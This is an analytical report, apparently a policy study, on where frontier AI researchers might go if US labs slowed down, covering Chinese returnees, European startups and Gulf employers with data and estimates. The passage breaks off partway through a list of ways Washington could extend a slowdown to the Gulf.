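DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025, names its researchers on its technical papers. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to trace where those researchers had worked. Their 2026 update, published by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, covers 356 people on seven papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, and most of those were now in China.

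These numbers can't show what share of Chinese researchers in the United States return to China, because almost everyone who works for DeepSeek is in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, 30 go home, and 20 of those join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's authors would find 20 people with American experience, all of whom had returned. It would miss the 970 who stayed at Google or Stanford, and its result would be the same if 600 had gone home and 20 of them had joined DeepSeek.

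Many of the American ties were also slight. The first version of Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63 per cent of the authors with US ties had spent just one year in the country. These were probably visiting students more often than experienced engineers. Such short stays may also explain why The Economist could report that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree, even though only 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese records.

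The update found that the length of a researcher's stay in America did not predict whether they returned, but only 13 people had stayed for five years or more. About 30 per cent of the researchers who had moved between countries were last recorded outside China, although all of them had written papers for DeepSeek. Some may have left the company. Others may have out-of-date records, or OpenAlex may have mixed up their papers with those of someone who shares their name.

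The study is much better evidence that a Chinese company built models close to the frontier with a team made up mostly of people who had never worked abroad. If US labs slowed down, the researchers advancing Chinese AI would mostly be people already in China, and returnees would add to a workforce that can manage without them.

### Chinese scientists who left after 2018

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that in practice often targeted academics. It openly investigated about 150 of them and brought criminal charges against two dozen, many for not declaring ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. The department dropped the name in 2022.

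*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to count Chinese-origin scientists who moved from the United States to China. By 2018, junior researchers were returning at four to five times the level of 2005 to 2010, and experienced researchers at three to four times. By 2021 the figure had reached five to six times, except in the life sciences. The rise began well before 2018, so the China Initiative can explain only part of it. The multiples also start from a low base, and according to the study, very few Chinese-American scientists and engineers in the United States have gone back.

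Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities in the winter of 2021–22. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Respondents were volunteers, and Xie and colleagues warn that the answers probably exaggerate the campaign's effect. The Carnegie follow-up also shows that thinking about leaving does not mean a researcher will leave.

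Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. More than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in the first eight months of 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026).

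Lab staff have less reason to be afraid than these professors did. Most of the scientists who planned to avoid federal grants feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms that an engineer at Anthropic doesn't fill in. But two-thirds of the respondents who felt unsafe cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers in general. If the US government enforced a slowdown by requiring labs to get licences before sharing their methods with Chinese colleagues, or by treating those colleagues as likely leakers, the same fear could spread to companies.

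It isn't clear whether the best researchers are the most likely to return to China. The Stanford brief covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, where the number of returnees grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Stronger scientists became slightly more likely to return than weaker ones, but nearly all of that shift came from chemistry. Among US-trained PhD graduates in general, those who stay in the US are cited a little more than those who leave.

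### Economic catch-up and return

Migrants may also go home because home has become richer. Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026), in *Catch-Up and Come Home*, tested this with GitHub, a website where programmers share code and often list where they live. They found 277,502 developers who had moved between countries from 2012 to 2026, and 13,670 who had later gone back to the first country on their record. For each one, they measured how far the home country had caught up since the person left:

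$$C = \ln\frac{H_1}{D_1} - \ln\frac{H_0}{D_0}$$

Here $H$ and $D$ are income per head in the home country and the destination. The subscript 0 marks the year of departure and 1 the current year. $C$ starts at zero and rises if the home country grows faster. Varga and colleagues then compared people who had taken the same route in different years, such as two engineers who left China for the United States in 2015 and 2019. This removes the effect of anything permanent about the route, such as distance or language.

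Catch-up ($C$) raised the chance of return, with a coefficient of 0.315. On IMF forecasts, $C$ for China will grow by 0.21 by 2035, which would multiply the return rate of Chinese developers abroad by $e^{0.315 \times 0.21}$, or about 1.07. That would raise the rate from about 1.8 to 1.9 per cent a year, so China's growth alone is unlikely to cause a mass return.

A slowdown that halved researchers' American pay would narrow the gap by much more, 0.69 on the same scale. The formula would then give a return rate of about 2.2 per cent, which is probably too low for frontier researchers. The coefficient comes from national incomes, which change slowly, whereas a person would notice at once if their own pay halved. The formula also leaves out the loss of interesting work.

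The data cover ordinary programmers, many of whom never update their profiles, so the true rates are higher than the measured ones. Each extra year abroad lowers the odds of going home by about 11 per cent, so a lab researcher who has been in California for ten years is much less likely to go home than one who arrived two years ago.

### Recent returnees and the people who stayed

Wu Yonghui worked at Google for about 17 years, most recently on its Gemini models, and joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's models. Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, worked on AI agents at OpenAI, and became chief AI scientist at Tencent in 2025. (He is not the physicist of the same name who left Anthropic.) When Tencent merged its language and multimodal teams in July 2026, it put Yao in charge of the new department, according to ChinaTechNews.

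Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, interned at Google and Meta, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, and returned to China despite interest from Apple, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Yang never held a permanent job at an American lab. Sheehan and Zhuang date the return to 2023, but that is when Yang founded Moonshot. By July 2026, one ranking placed the company's Kimi K3 model alongside the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yang's return has probably helped Chinese AI more than any other, but a count of people leaving US labs would have missed it because Yang went back as a new graduate.

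The Financial Times counted more than thirty recent returns in a single year. Carnegie's 2025 survey found about 1,500 Chinese-origin conference authors working in the United States among the people whose careers it could trace. If those it could not trace were similar, the total would be about 3,700. Thirty people are 2 per cent of 1,500 and 0.8 per cent of 3,700. This is only a rough check on the other estimates, because a newspaper will miss junior staff and some of the people it counted may not write conference papers.

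| Source | People | What happened | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin AI authors in the US in 2019 | 10 worked in China by 2025 | 1.7% |
| Varga and colleagues | Software developers from China living abroad | Returned home | 1.8% |
| Financial Times | Individual AI researchers | More than 30 returned | 0.8 to 2% |
| Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions | Chinese nationals with new US doctorates | 17% left for any country within five years | 3.7% |

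The first three rows show similar figures, although they measure different groups in different ways. At a lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 150 to 500 have ties to China, 2 per cent of those with ties would be three to ten people a year. All four rows describe people who could have kept doing the work they wanted in America.

### What draws researchers back

**Responsibility.** Wu and Yao each got a research organisation to run. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that many Chinese professionals in the United States face a "bamboo ceiling", a set of prejudices and habits that keeps Asians out of senior posts. A slowdown could make this worse, because labs that stop growing have fewer promotions to offer. But China has very few jobs like Wu's, and once the first dozen or so returnees had taken them, later ones would have to accept more junior posts.

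A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." A US slowdown would change the availability of frontier work more than any other factor in the decision to return. The student can now find such work in both countries, but if American labs stopped, only China would offer it, unless Chinese labs also agreed to slow down.

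Family matters to many returnees, and a slowdown wouldn't directly change that. Early-career researchers who had moved back told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being close to their families outweighed the drawbacks. Many urban Chinese researchers in their thirties are only children, with no siblings to look after their parents. If the work in California became ordinary, family would count for more. So would pay, since the best Chinese packages already compete with what many American lab staff earn.

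### What keeps them in America

Computing power is the main professional reason to stay in the United States. US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and have made AI development there more expensive and less certain, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export rules. A specialist in very large training runs would usually have fewer and weaker chips in Hangzhou than in San Francisco.

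A slowdown would partly cancel this advantage. A researcher who is legally barred from using 100,000 chips in Texas may find 20,000 in China attractive. The US government would have good reason to respond by tightening its chip controls, because a slowdown that let China overtake the US would be hard to defend in Congress.

Long working hours, however, make Chinese employers less attractive. Chinese technology companies are notorious for "996", working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, and some of the returnees who spoke to The Economist complained of long hours and fierce competition. American labs also work people hard. If a slowdown shortened their staff's hours, the difference would grow, and parents of young children might value the extra time at home more than the chance to work on a larger training run.

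Politics is a drawback in both countries. Lee mentioned the political and bureaucratic constraints on Chinese academia and said that some returnees lose their international collaborators. A researcher who signed a public letter asking the US government to help pace AI development could not expect to campaign as freely in China. A slowdown would not change these drawbacks, though they would do less to deter researchers who feel unwelcome in America.

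Researchers with children often time a return to China around schooling. A ten-year-old raised in Palo Alto may speak Mandarin at home but read far too little of it for a Beijing classroom, and the university entrance exam makes a late switch very risky. International schools avoid the problem and cost roughly 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) a year, which a senior researcher can afford. Parents are still more likely to move before a child starts school or after the child leaves for university than in between. A slowdown of a year or two would end before many families reached a convenient time to move.

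### Chinese limits on leaving again

Since 2026, a researcher who returns to China may find it hard to leave. Officials first restricted travel by people at DeepSeek, and in May Bloomberg reported that they had extended the restrictions to top AI staff at other private companies, including Alibaba. These staff need official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some have had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

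In September officials extended the travel restrictions to some executives' spouses and children, who now need permission even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. The officials have not banned travel, and it isn't clear whether the rules cover every restricted person's family. Nobody has published the number of people affected.

A separate regulation that took effect on 15 September lets the authorities stop citizens who have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving China, if the violation could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. 宋 and 管, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the regulation doesn't make everyone ask for approval to travel. But its terms are vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China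 imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China uses the rule only from actual cases.

China may have imposed an exit ban even before the regulation existed. According to CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control organisation, the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving China in March 2026, while Meta was trying to buy the company. Beijing later made Meta undo the deal.

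These limits matter most to people who would otherwise try China for a while. A researcher at a US lab who expects a slowdown to last 18 months might take a job in Shanghai and plan to come back. If the Shanghai employer is important enough, they may need permission to visit their children at an American university, and this is more likely in senior jobs. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, Bloomberg suggested that the policy could make ambitious people choose early in their careers between China and the rest of the world. Having to choose could also keep some Chinese graduates in America for good.

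The restrictions would probably stay in place after a US slowdown, because the slowdown would make every frontier researcher in China more valuable. This would be true even though Beijing might worry less about losing technology to American companies.

### How many people Chinese companies could take

A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimated in late 2026 that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. This is the impression of one person who sees job openings, not computing budgets, but it is still the best available guide to how many employers could offer a returning pretraining specialist the same kind of work.

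Each of these companies could probably hire dozens of people a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in the past year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. If a dozen companies each hired 30 people from American labs, they would hire 360 in a year, more than ten times the number that the Financial Times counted. Some would strain their budgets to do so, and several hundred extra researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips. The tenth pretraining expert to join a team would also add much less than the first.

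Chinese employers have also become choosier, and now look mainly for people who joined a leading AI lab straight from a top university and have delivered whole projects under commercial pressure. An engineer with three years at OpenAI fits that description better than most people who publish at conferences, so the people whose departure would most worry US officials would also get offers most easily. Someone hoping to run a department would have more trouble, because the big companies are merging research teams and cutting managers.

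Chinese carmakers, drug companies and makers of heavy machinery are also bidding for AI specialists, and investors readily back founders who leave the big technology companies. Most of those founders avoid general-purpose models. A returnee who improves a factory in Changsha would count as a loss to the United States in a talent survey but would do little to undermine a slowdown.

Researchers could also join a Chinese company without leaving America. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, and it recruited at NeurIPS 2025 in both English and Chinese. A US law would cover frontier work in those offices, but a voluntary agreement among the American labs would not, so ByteDance could offer the labs' staff jobs nearby.

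### Researchers who aren't from China

Very few people without family or educational ties to China go there to work on AI. China's best-known recruitment scheme, the Thousand Talents programme, had brought in more than 7,000 experts by 2018. Most were overseas Chinese, and only about 100 of the total were top AI researchers, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025). The Carnegie count of conference authors implies that only about 50 of those in China have an American first degree, and some of them probably grew up in Chinese families. The new K visa has not visibly changed this.

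Most of the reasons Chinese researchers have to return don't apply to researchers from other countries. They usually have no family in China and would have to work in a language that takes years to learn. Foreigners also risk being unable to leave, since Chinese law already lets officials stop foreign criminal suspects at the border. Americans would also have to consider that the US government could extend its rules on US persons to Chinese AI labs.

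A slowdown would also make frontier work in China more attractive to these researchers, but their chance of going is very low to begin with. If it is one in a thousand, a slowdown that raised it tenfold would lead one in a hundred to go. A few might go for an exceptional offer, or because they strongly believe that AI should not slow down. Most who wanted to leave the United States would have easier choices in Europe, where they could work in English, bring their families and leave whenever they liked.

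## European and British employers

A French researcher who leaves San Francisco for Paris needs no visa, can bring their family, and can often keep working in English, but finding frontier work there is harder. An employer's absorptive capacity is the number of researchers it can both pay and supply with enough computing power for frontier work. A company with money for 500 researchers but chips for only 50 has a capacity of 50.

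### European-owned labs

Mistral, in Paris, is the European-owned company that comes closest to training general-purpose models at frontier scale. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, partly to expand its research and training capacity, according to the company's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Scaleup Europe Fund, a European Commission initiative, co-led it.

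Mistral has grown very fast. It says it hired its 100th employee in September 2024, and VentureBeat (2026) reports that it had 1,000 by May 2026. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Mistral AI have?* gives a figure of 1,277 for June, but this is probably too high, because it also counts 138 employees in 2023, before Mistral says it hired its 100th. Many of the staff sell AI to companies or install it for them. In September, a job board run by Andreessen Horowitz, one of Mistral's investors, listed openings for AI scientists in Paris, Amsterdam and Linz, as well as for a recruiting manager and a "deployment strategist" for government clients.

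Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Large 4, in October. The company's early results suggest that the model competes with Chinese open models on several tasks but not with the best American systems, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). LeMagIT's *Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and called the model's running cost its biggest flaw.

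Other European-owned labs specialise. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, Germany, makes image models, and its founders helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. Helsing, in Munich, makes military software and drones. Either could offer a pretraining specialist interesting work, but it would do little to advance the general-purpose models that a slowdown is meant to restrain.

### New companies led by senior researchers

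Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, spent 12 years at Meta before leaving to build AMI. He thinks large language models will never reach real intelligence, and his company is building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world works (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Cathay Capital, *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution*, 2026). At the time it had about a dozen researchers and planned to have 50 staff within six months, according to the Dutch technology site ioplus.

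David Silver led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the system that beat a world champion at Go, and left the company to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April, and by September it had hired six senior people it calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

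Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and launched Metis Reasoning in London that October. The company argues in its white paper that no amount of scaling can solve a significant set of problems, according to Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*.

The table gives the latest available figures. Those for Black Forest Labs and Helsing date from 2025.

| Employer | Main base | Latest large funding round | Staff | Main work |
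|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Paris | €3 billion | About 1,000 | General-purpose models, data centres |
| Black Forest Labs | Freiburg | $300 million | About 50 | Image models |
| Helsing | Munich | €600 million | Several hundred | Defence |
| AMI | Paris | $1.03 billion | A dozen researchers in March, 50 staff planned | World models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | London | $1.1 billion | No published total | Reinforcement learning |
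| Metis Reasoning | London | No published figure | 12 | Reasoning that people can audit |

All three new companies are pursuing approaches other than ever larger language models. This suits Europe, where chips are scarcer, and if one of the approaches works, each researcher may need far less computing power than at a US lab. But it also makes the companies a poor match for someone whose main skill is keeping a huge language-model training run going. AMI might appeal more to researchers who think a slowdown is a mistake. LeCun has "zero concerns" about AI agents that have escaped their test environments, and called Amodei "deluded" in Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

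### Universities and public institutes

European universities employ many AI researchers. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, alone lists more than 110 professors (Machado, 2026, *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant*). New permanent posts are much rarer. The Paris Brain Institute received 96 applications before announcing two new junior team leaders in AI, according to its *Artificial intelligence and data science*, and the second won't start until September 2027.

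Grants are also small next to the cost of training. A Synergy Grant from the European Research Council supports two to four lead researchers, normally with up to €10 million over six years. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the whole grant would rent about 4.7 million chip-hours. Training Large 4 took 5.9 million, using 4,000 chips for roughly two months.

Some public supercomputers are large enough for serious training. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has more than 5,000. However, researchers have to apply for time and share the machines with people modelling the climate or designing drugs. A university team could probably train a respectable open model this way, but not run the constant experiments that a frontier lab's staff are used to.

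Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and gets access to frontier models before their release. According to Semafor's *US losing edge in AI talent pool* (2025), London was becoming the centre of AI safety work, helped by Google DeepMind's presence. A researcher who left California for a safety job in London might well help a slowdown succeed.

### How many researchers Mistral could supply

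Mistral publishes enough about its money and chips for a rough estimate of its absorptive capacity, $A$:

$$A = \min\left(\frac{B}{w},\ \frac{sG - T}{g}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the yearly budget for frontier researchers and $w$ is the yearly cost of one. $G$ is the number of chips the company has, $s$ the share it keeps for its own research and training, $T$ the number its main training run uses, and $g$ the number each researcher needs for experiments. The smaller of the two results is the limit.

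If Mistral spent a quarter of its new €3 billion on frontier researchers over three years, and each cost €1 million a year including employer's taxes, it could pay 250 of them.

Mistral's chip count is less certain. Banks financed 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips at its data centre south of Paris, bringing the site's total power capacity to 44 megawatts, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks. Nvidia says 18,000 of its slightly older GB200 systems are already running. If the site held both sets, it would have less than 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which is too little once cooling and networking are included, so the two figures probably overlap. The calculation uses the loan figure of 13,800.

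Mistral also plans to reach 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, which would power about 62,700 chips at the same ratio.

| | Late 2026 | End of 2027, if the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 13,800 | 62,700 |
| Kept for Mistral's own work (two-thirds, assumed) | 9,200 | 41,800 |
| Used in the main training run | 4,000 | 20,000 (assumed) |
| Left for experiments | 5,200 | 21,800 |
| Researchers it could supply, at 50 chips each (assumed) | 104 | 436 |
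| Researchers it could pay | 250 | 250 |
| Absorptive capacity | 104 | 250 |

Chips are the limit now, and money would be the limit by the end of 2027. If each researcher needed 100 chips, the first figure would fall to 52 and the second to 218.

Even the figure of 104 is generous, because it counts people working at the scale of Large 4. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the training run used 4,000 chips. If they ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run took between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 calculations, well below the 10^26 threshold in the abandoned US rule on model weights. If frontier work is defined strictly, as needing tens of thousands of chips in one run, Mistral's capacity today is close to zero.

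These figures also include the researchers Mistral already has. If a tenth of its 1,000 staff do frontier research, they use nearly all of today's capacity, and the company would have room for about 150 more researchers by the end of 2027.

If two in five of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are researchers or engineers, it has about 2,100 technical staff, and Mistral's newcomers would equal about 7 per cent of that number. The gap in computing power is much wider. Mistral plans to invest €4 billion in data centres, while Anthropic has committed about 170 times as much to buying computing power.

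If AMI and Ineffable each spend half their money on rented chips over three years and use half of those chips for experiments, a similar calculation gives each a capacity of about 80 researchers. European-owned labs might have room for about 250 newcomers in total by the end of 2027, beyond the people they have already hired or planned to hire. The specialised companies and public institutes could employ more, but few of those people would work on frontier models.

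A slowdown could change these numbers. Investors might put more money into European labs if the American ones stopped advancing. By the same method, each extra $1 billion over three years would support about 75 researchers, so supporting 1,000 would take about $13 billion. If US labs bought fewer chips, Mistral could also get them sooner. A 20,000-chip run that looks modest in 2027 would be much closer to the frontier if American models had stopped improving.

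### Europeans in the United States

There appears to be no published count of Europeans at the leading US labs, and no study has tracked them as Sheehan and Zhuang tracked Chinese-origin researchers. The Carnegie Endowment count of conference authors allows only a guess. China and the United States account for 70 per cent of first degrees in the sample. If Europe accounts for a third of the rest, about 1,000 of the researchers took their first degree there. Of these, 60 per cent have stayed in Europe and roughly 400 now work elsewhere. If two-thirds of the 400 are in the United States, there are about 270 there, or nearly 700 if the researchers whose careers Ma and Yang couldn't trace are similar.

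If 2 per cent of those 700 went home each year, as seems to be the case for Chinese researchers, Europe would get about 14 people back. The real rate may be higher, because American government surveys have long found that Europeans with American science doctorates are less likely to stay in the US than Chinese or Indian graduates.

Europe loses so many of its graduates partly because they leave before they start their careers. American universities admit students to funded doctorates straight after a first degree, and many of those students stay to work for American companies. European universities also train fewer of the field's top researchers than they used to, at least relative to Asia. ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of Carnegie's ranking of leading institutions since 2022, although Europe became slightly more attractive as a place to work. According to City AM's *China overtakes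 UK in AI talent race*, nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors at the 2025 conference were Chinese, and none was British.

Successful European companies also tend to be bought by foreign ones. Google bought DeepMind, and in 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a large Finnish AI lab. A count by place of work would include a German graduate at DeepMind in London among the researchers Europe has retained, even though a Californian company owns their employer.

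### Reasons to go back

Family is probably the most common reason for researchers to move to a European or British employer. A Dutch engineer in San Francisco is a ten-hour flight from their parents, who could help look after a grandchild if the engineer lived in Utrecht. People who dislike recent American policy on immigration or science have another reason to move.

The European Research Council gives extra start-up funding to grant winners who move to Europe from elsewhere, and British universities can host its grants because Britain rejoined the EU's research programme in 2024. Tax rules may matter more than grants to someone with shares in a US lab. A person who moves to Britain after at least ten years abroad pays no British tax on foreign gains for the first four years, so a returning Briton could sell Anthropic shares in that time without owing British tax, though they might still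 owe US tax. France exempts part of a newcomer's salary from income tax for up to eight years, and returning French citizens can qualify.

A green card could complicate the move, because a US law that applied to US persons would require the holder to give up the card before starting work in Paris. Europeans are probably more likely to have one than their Indian or Chinese colleagues, since Europeans usually have a shorter wait.

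### What keeps them in America

The smaller training runs matter most to specialists in large-scale training. Someone who has managed a run on 50,000 chips would learn little from one on 4,000, and their skills might go out of date.

Tax rules on share options are another obstacle. Britain's most generous scheme taxes employees' gains as capital rather than as pay, but it is open only to companies with less than £120 million in assets and caps each person's options at £250,000. Ineffable has raised far too much to qualify. Mistral can issue French warrants, but an employee who has worked there for less than three years pays nearly half the gain in tax instead of about 30 per cent. Someone who came to Paris to wait out a two-year slowdown and sold their shares on leaving would therefore pay the higher rate.

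Researchers choosing an employer also think about where they could work afterwards. San Francisco has several frontier labs, but Paris has only one large European-owned developer of general-purpose models. Germany's best-known contender, Aleph Alpha, switched in 2024 from competing with OpenAI to helping companies and governments use AI. London offers more choice, but mainly because American labs have offices there. A couple who both train frontier models would find it especially hard to leave California for a city with one suitable employer.

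### Whether the new startups change the picture

Optimists point out that AMI and Ineffable each raised more than $1 billion before they had a product, and that very senior people chose to lead them. Ten years ago, a researcher starting a company on that scale would almost certainly have gone to California. Friends often follow, as four of Silver's former colleagues did. A researcher in San Francisco may consider moving more seriously if a respected former boss is hiring in London.

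Most of these researchers did not move from America to Europe. Silver and Graepel left a lab based in London, so they could start new companies without leaving the city. LeCun gave the October interview in New York, near AMI's office there, and AMI also has research sites in Montreal and Singapore. The new companies are good evidence that Europe can keep senior researchers who already live there and fund their ideas, but much weaker evidence that it can bring people back from America.

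Sceptics reply that many of the best jobs in Europe are at US companies. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* that OpenAI alone plans to hire 450 people in Ireland, including staff for an applied AI lab. That is nearly half the size of Mistral's workforce in May, though few of the Irish jobs are likely to involve frontier research. If a US law stopped frontier work at the American offices in London and Zurich, their researchers would probably fill most of the 250 places before researchers in California could move.

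European-owned companies still depend on American technology. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable gets its Nvidia chips through Google Cloud. A law that bound US companies worldwide could therefore stop Google from renting out those chips for frontier training. Mistral is safer because it runs its own data centres, but its planned site in Sweden will need Nvidia's next generation of chips. The US government could delay that expansion by refusing export licences, without restricting where researchers may work.

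## The Gulf states and Singapore

European labs are short of chips, but the richest Gulf states have the money and electricity to install hundreds of thousands of them. Singapore has little room for data centres, but American and Chinese companies both do AI research there. A researcher from California could work in English in either place.

### Employers in the Gulf

The Gulf employer closest to frontier work is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 its Institute of Foundation Models released six language models called K2 Horizon. The institute's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), compares the largest with four open models released around the same time and ranks it first or second on most tests of coding and agent work. The model's main weakness is expert-level science. The comparison omits Kimi K3, the Chinese model that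 one ranking placed alongside the American flagships. Still, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model a score of 47 on its index, 30 points above the model's predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026).

The training runs were small by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes six calculations per token (a word or part of one) for each parameter the model uses to process it. By that rule, training all six models took about 9 × 10^24 calculations in total, less than half the lowest estimate for Mistral's Large 4 alone.

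| Employer | Base | Best-known models | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Foundation Models (MBZUAI) | Abu Dhabi | K2 Horizon | 94 people credited on K2 Horizon, some perhaps from outside partners |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi | Falcon | No recent figure |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi | Jais (Arabic), with MBZUAI | No published figure |
| Humain | Riyadh | ALLaM (Arabic) | 40 PhD researchers on ALLaM in 2025 |
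| KAUST, a Saudi university | Thuwal | AceGPT (Arabic), with Chinese partners | No separate figure |

The ALLaM figure comes from Ismail's *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model* (2025). Saudi Arabia created Humain in May 2025, largely by merging existing state teams, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*. The oil company Aramco has since taken a 49 per cent stake for $2.6 billion, as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports. That price values Humain at about $5.3 billion, less than a quarter of Mistral's valuation.

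Much Gulf research adapts models to Arabic. *Jais 3* (2026) takes finished K2 Horizon models and trains them further, which raised their average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points. A specialist in very large training runs would have little to do on such a project.

The Gulf's best-known recruits are senior academics. Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented an early kind of neural network for language and speech, joined KAUST from a Swiss institute in 2021. There appears to be no well-known case of a researcher leaving OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind for a Gulf employer.

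If a frontier researcher did join MBZUAI, their know-how could spread unusually far, because labs anywhere could copy what the institute publishes. For K2 Horizon, it released the training data, code and logs, along with 380 versions of the models saved at different stages of training. A Chinese company, by contrast, would normally keep a newcomer's methods to itself.

### What a researcher would gain and give up

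Abu Dhabi's tax-free pay and golden visas may appeal most to Indian engineers. More than a third of the UAE's residents are Indian, and Mumbai is about three hours away by air.

A researcher could find a job in Abu Dhabi harder to leave than to take, because the city has perhaps three employers that train large models, all with close ties to the same government.

Few foreigners can expect an official to nominate them for citizenship. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Peng Xiao, who runs G42, had given up American citizenship for an Emirati passport, but Xiao is not a typical employee. Critics of the government also face serious risks. In 2018 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who was researching the UAE's security policy, to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him days later. An engineer is unlikely to study anything so sensitive,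 but one who had campaigned for AI regulation in California would have to be much more careful in the UAE.

### The war with Iran

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies near an air base outside Abu Dhabi.

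Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. After Iranian attacks, the government will probably spread the rest across the country, and is considering air defences and underground sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But G42 said work was progressing as planned. Nvidia said the same of its projects in the region, according to *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026). The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to open in 2026.

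Nobody seems to have published figures on how the war affected recruitment. In June, *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (Jassem, 2026) reported that the UAE ranked second for net migration of AI talent. A ranking published four months into the war probably relies mostly on moves made before it began, and such rankings tend to count anyone with AI skills. Interceptors and thick concrete can protect chips, but they do less to reassure parents about moving to Abu Dhabi. The war has probably made the Gulf less attractive to researchers with families, even if every data centre opens on time.

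### How Washington could extend a slowdown to the Gulf

The UAE got access to advanced American chips by agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. Under its new export status, G42 can buy them without a licence until 2027, unless it changes its structure, as Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*. Saudi Arabia does not have that status. Washington would have at least three ways to make a slowdown apply in the Gulf:

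1. It could let G42's exemption lapse and grant new licences only to buyers that accept a limit on training. Chips already in the country would keep working, but they would fall behind newer ones within a few years.
2. A law that bound US companies worldwide would cover OpenAI and Oracle, which are both involved in Stargate UAE. The largest cluster in the region could then serve finished models but not train stronger ones.
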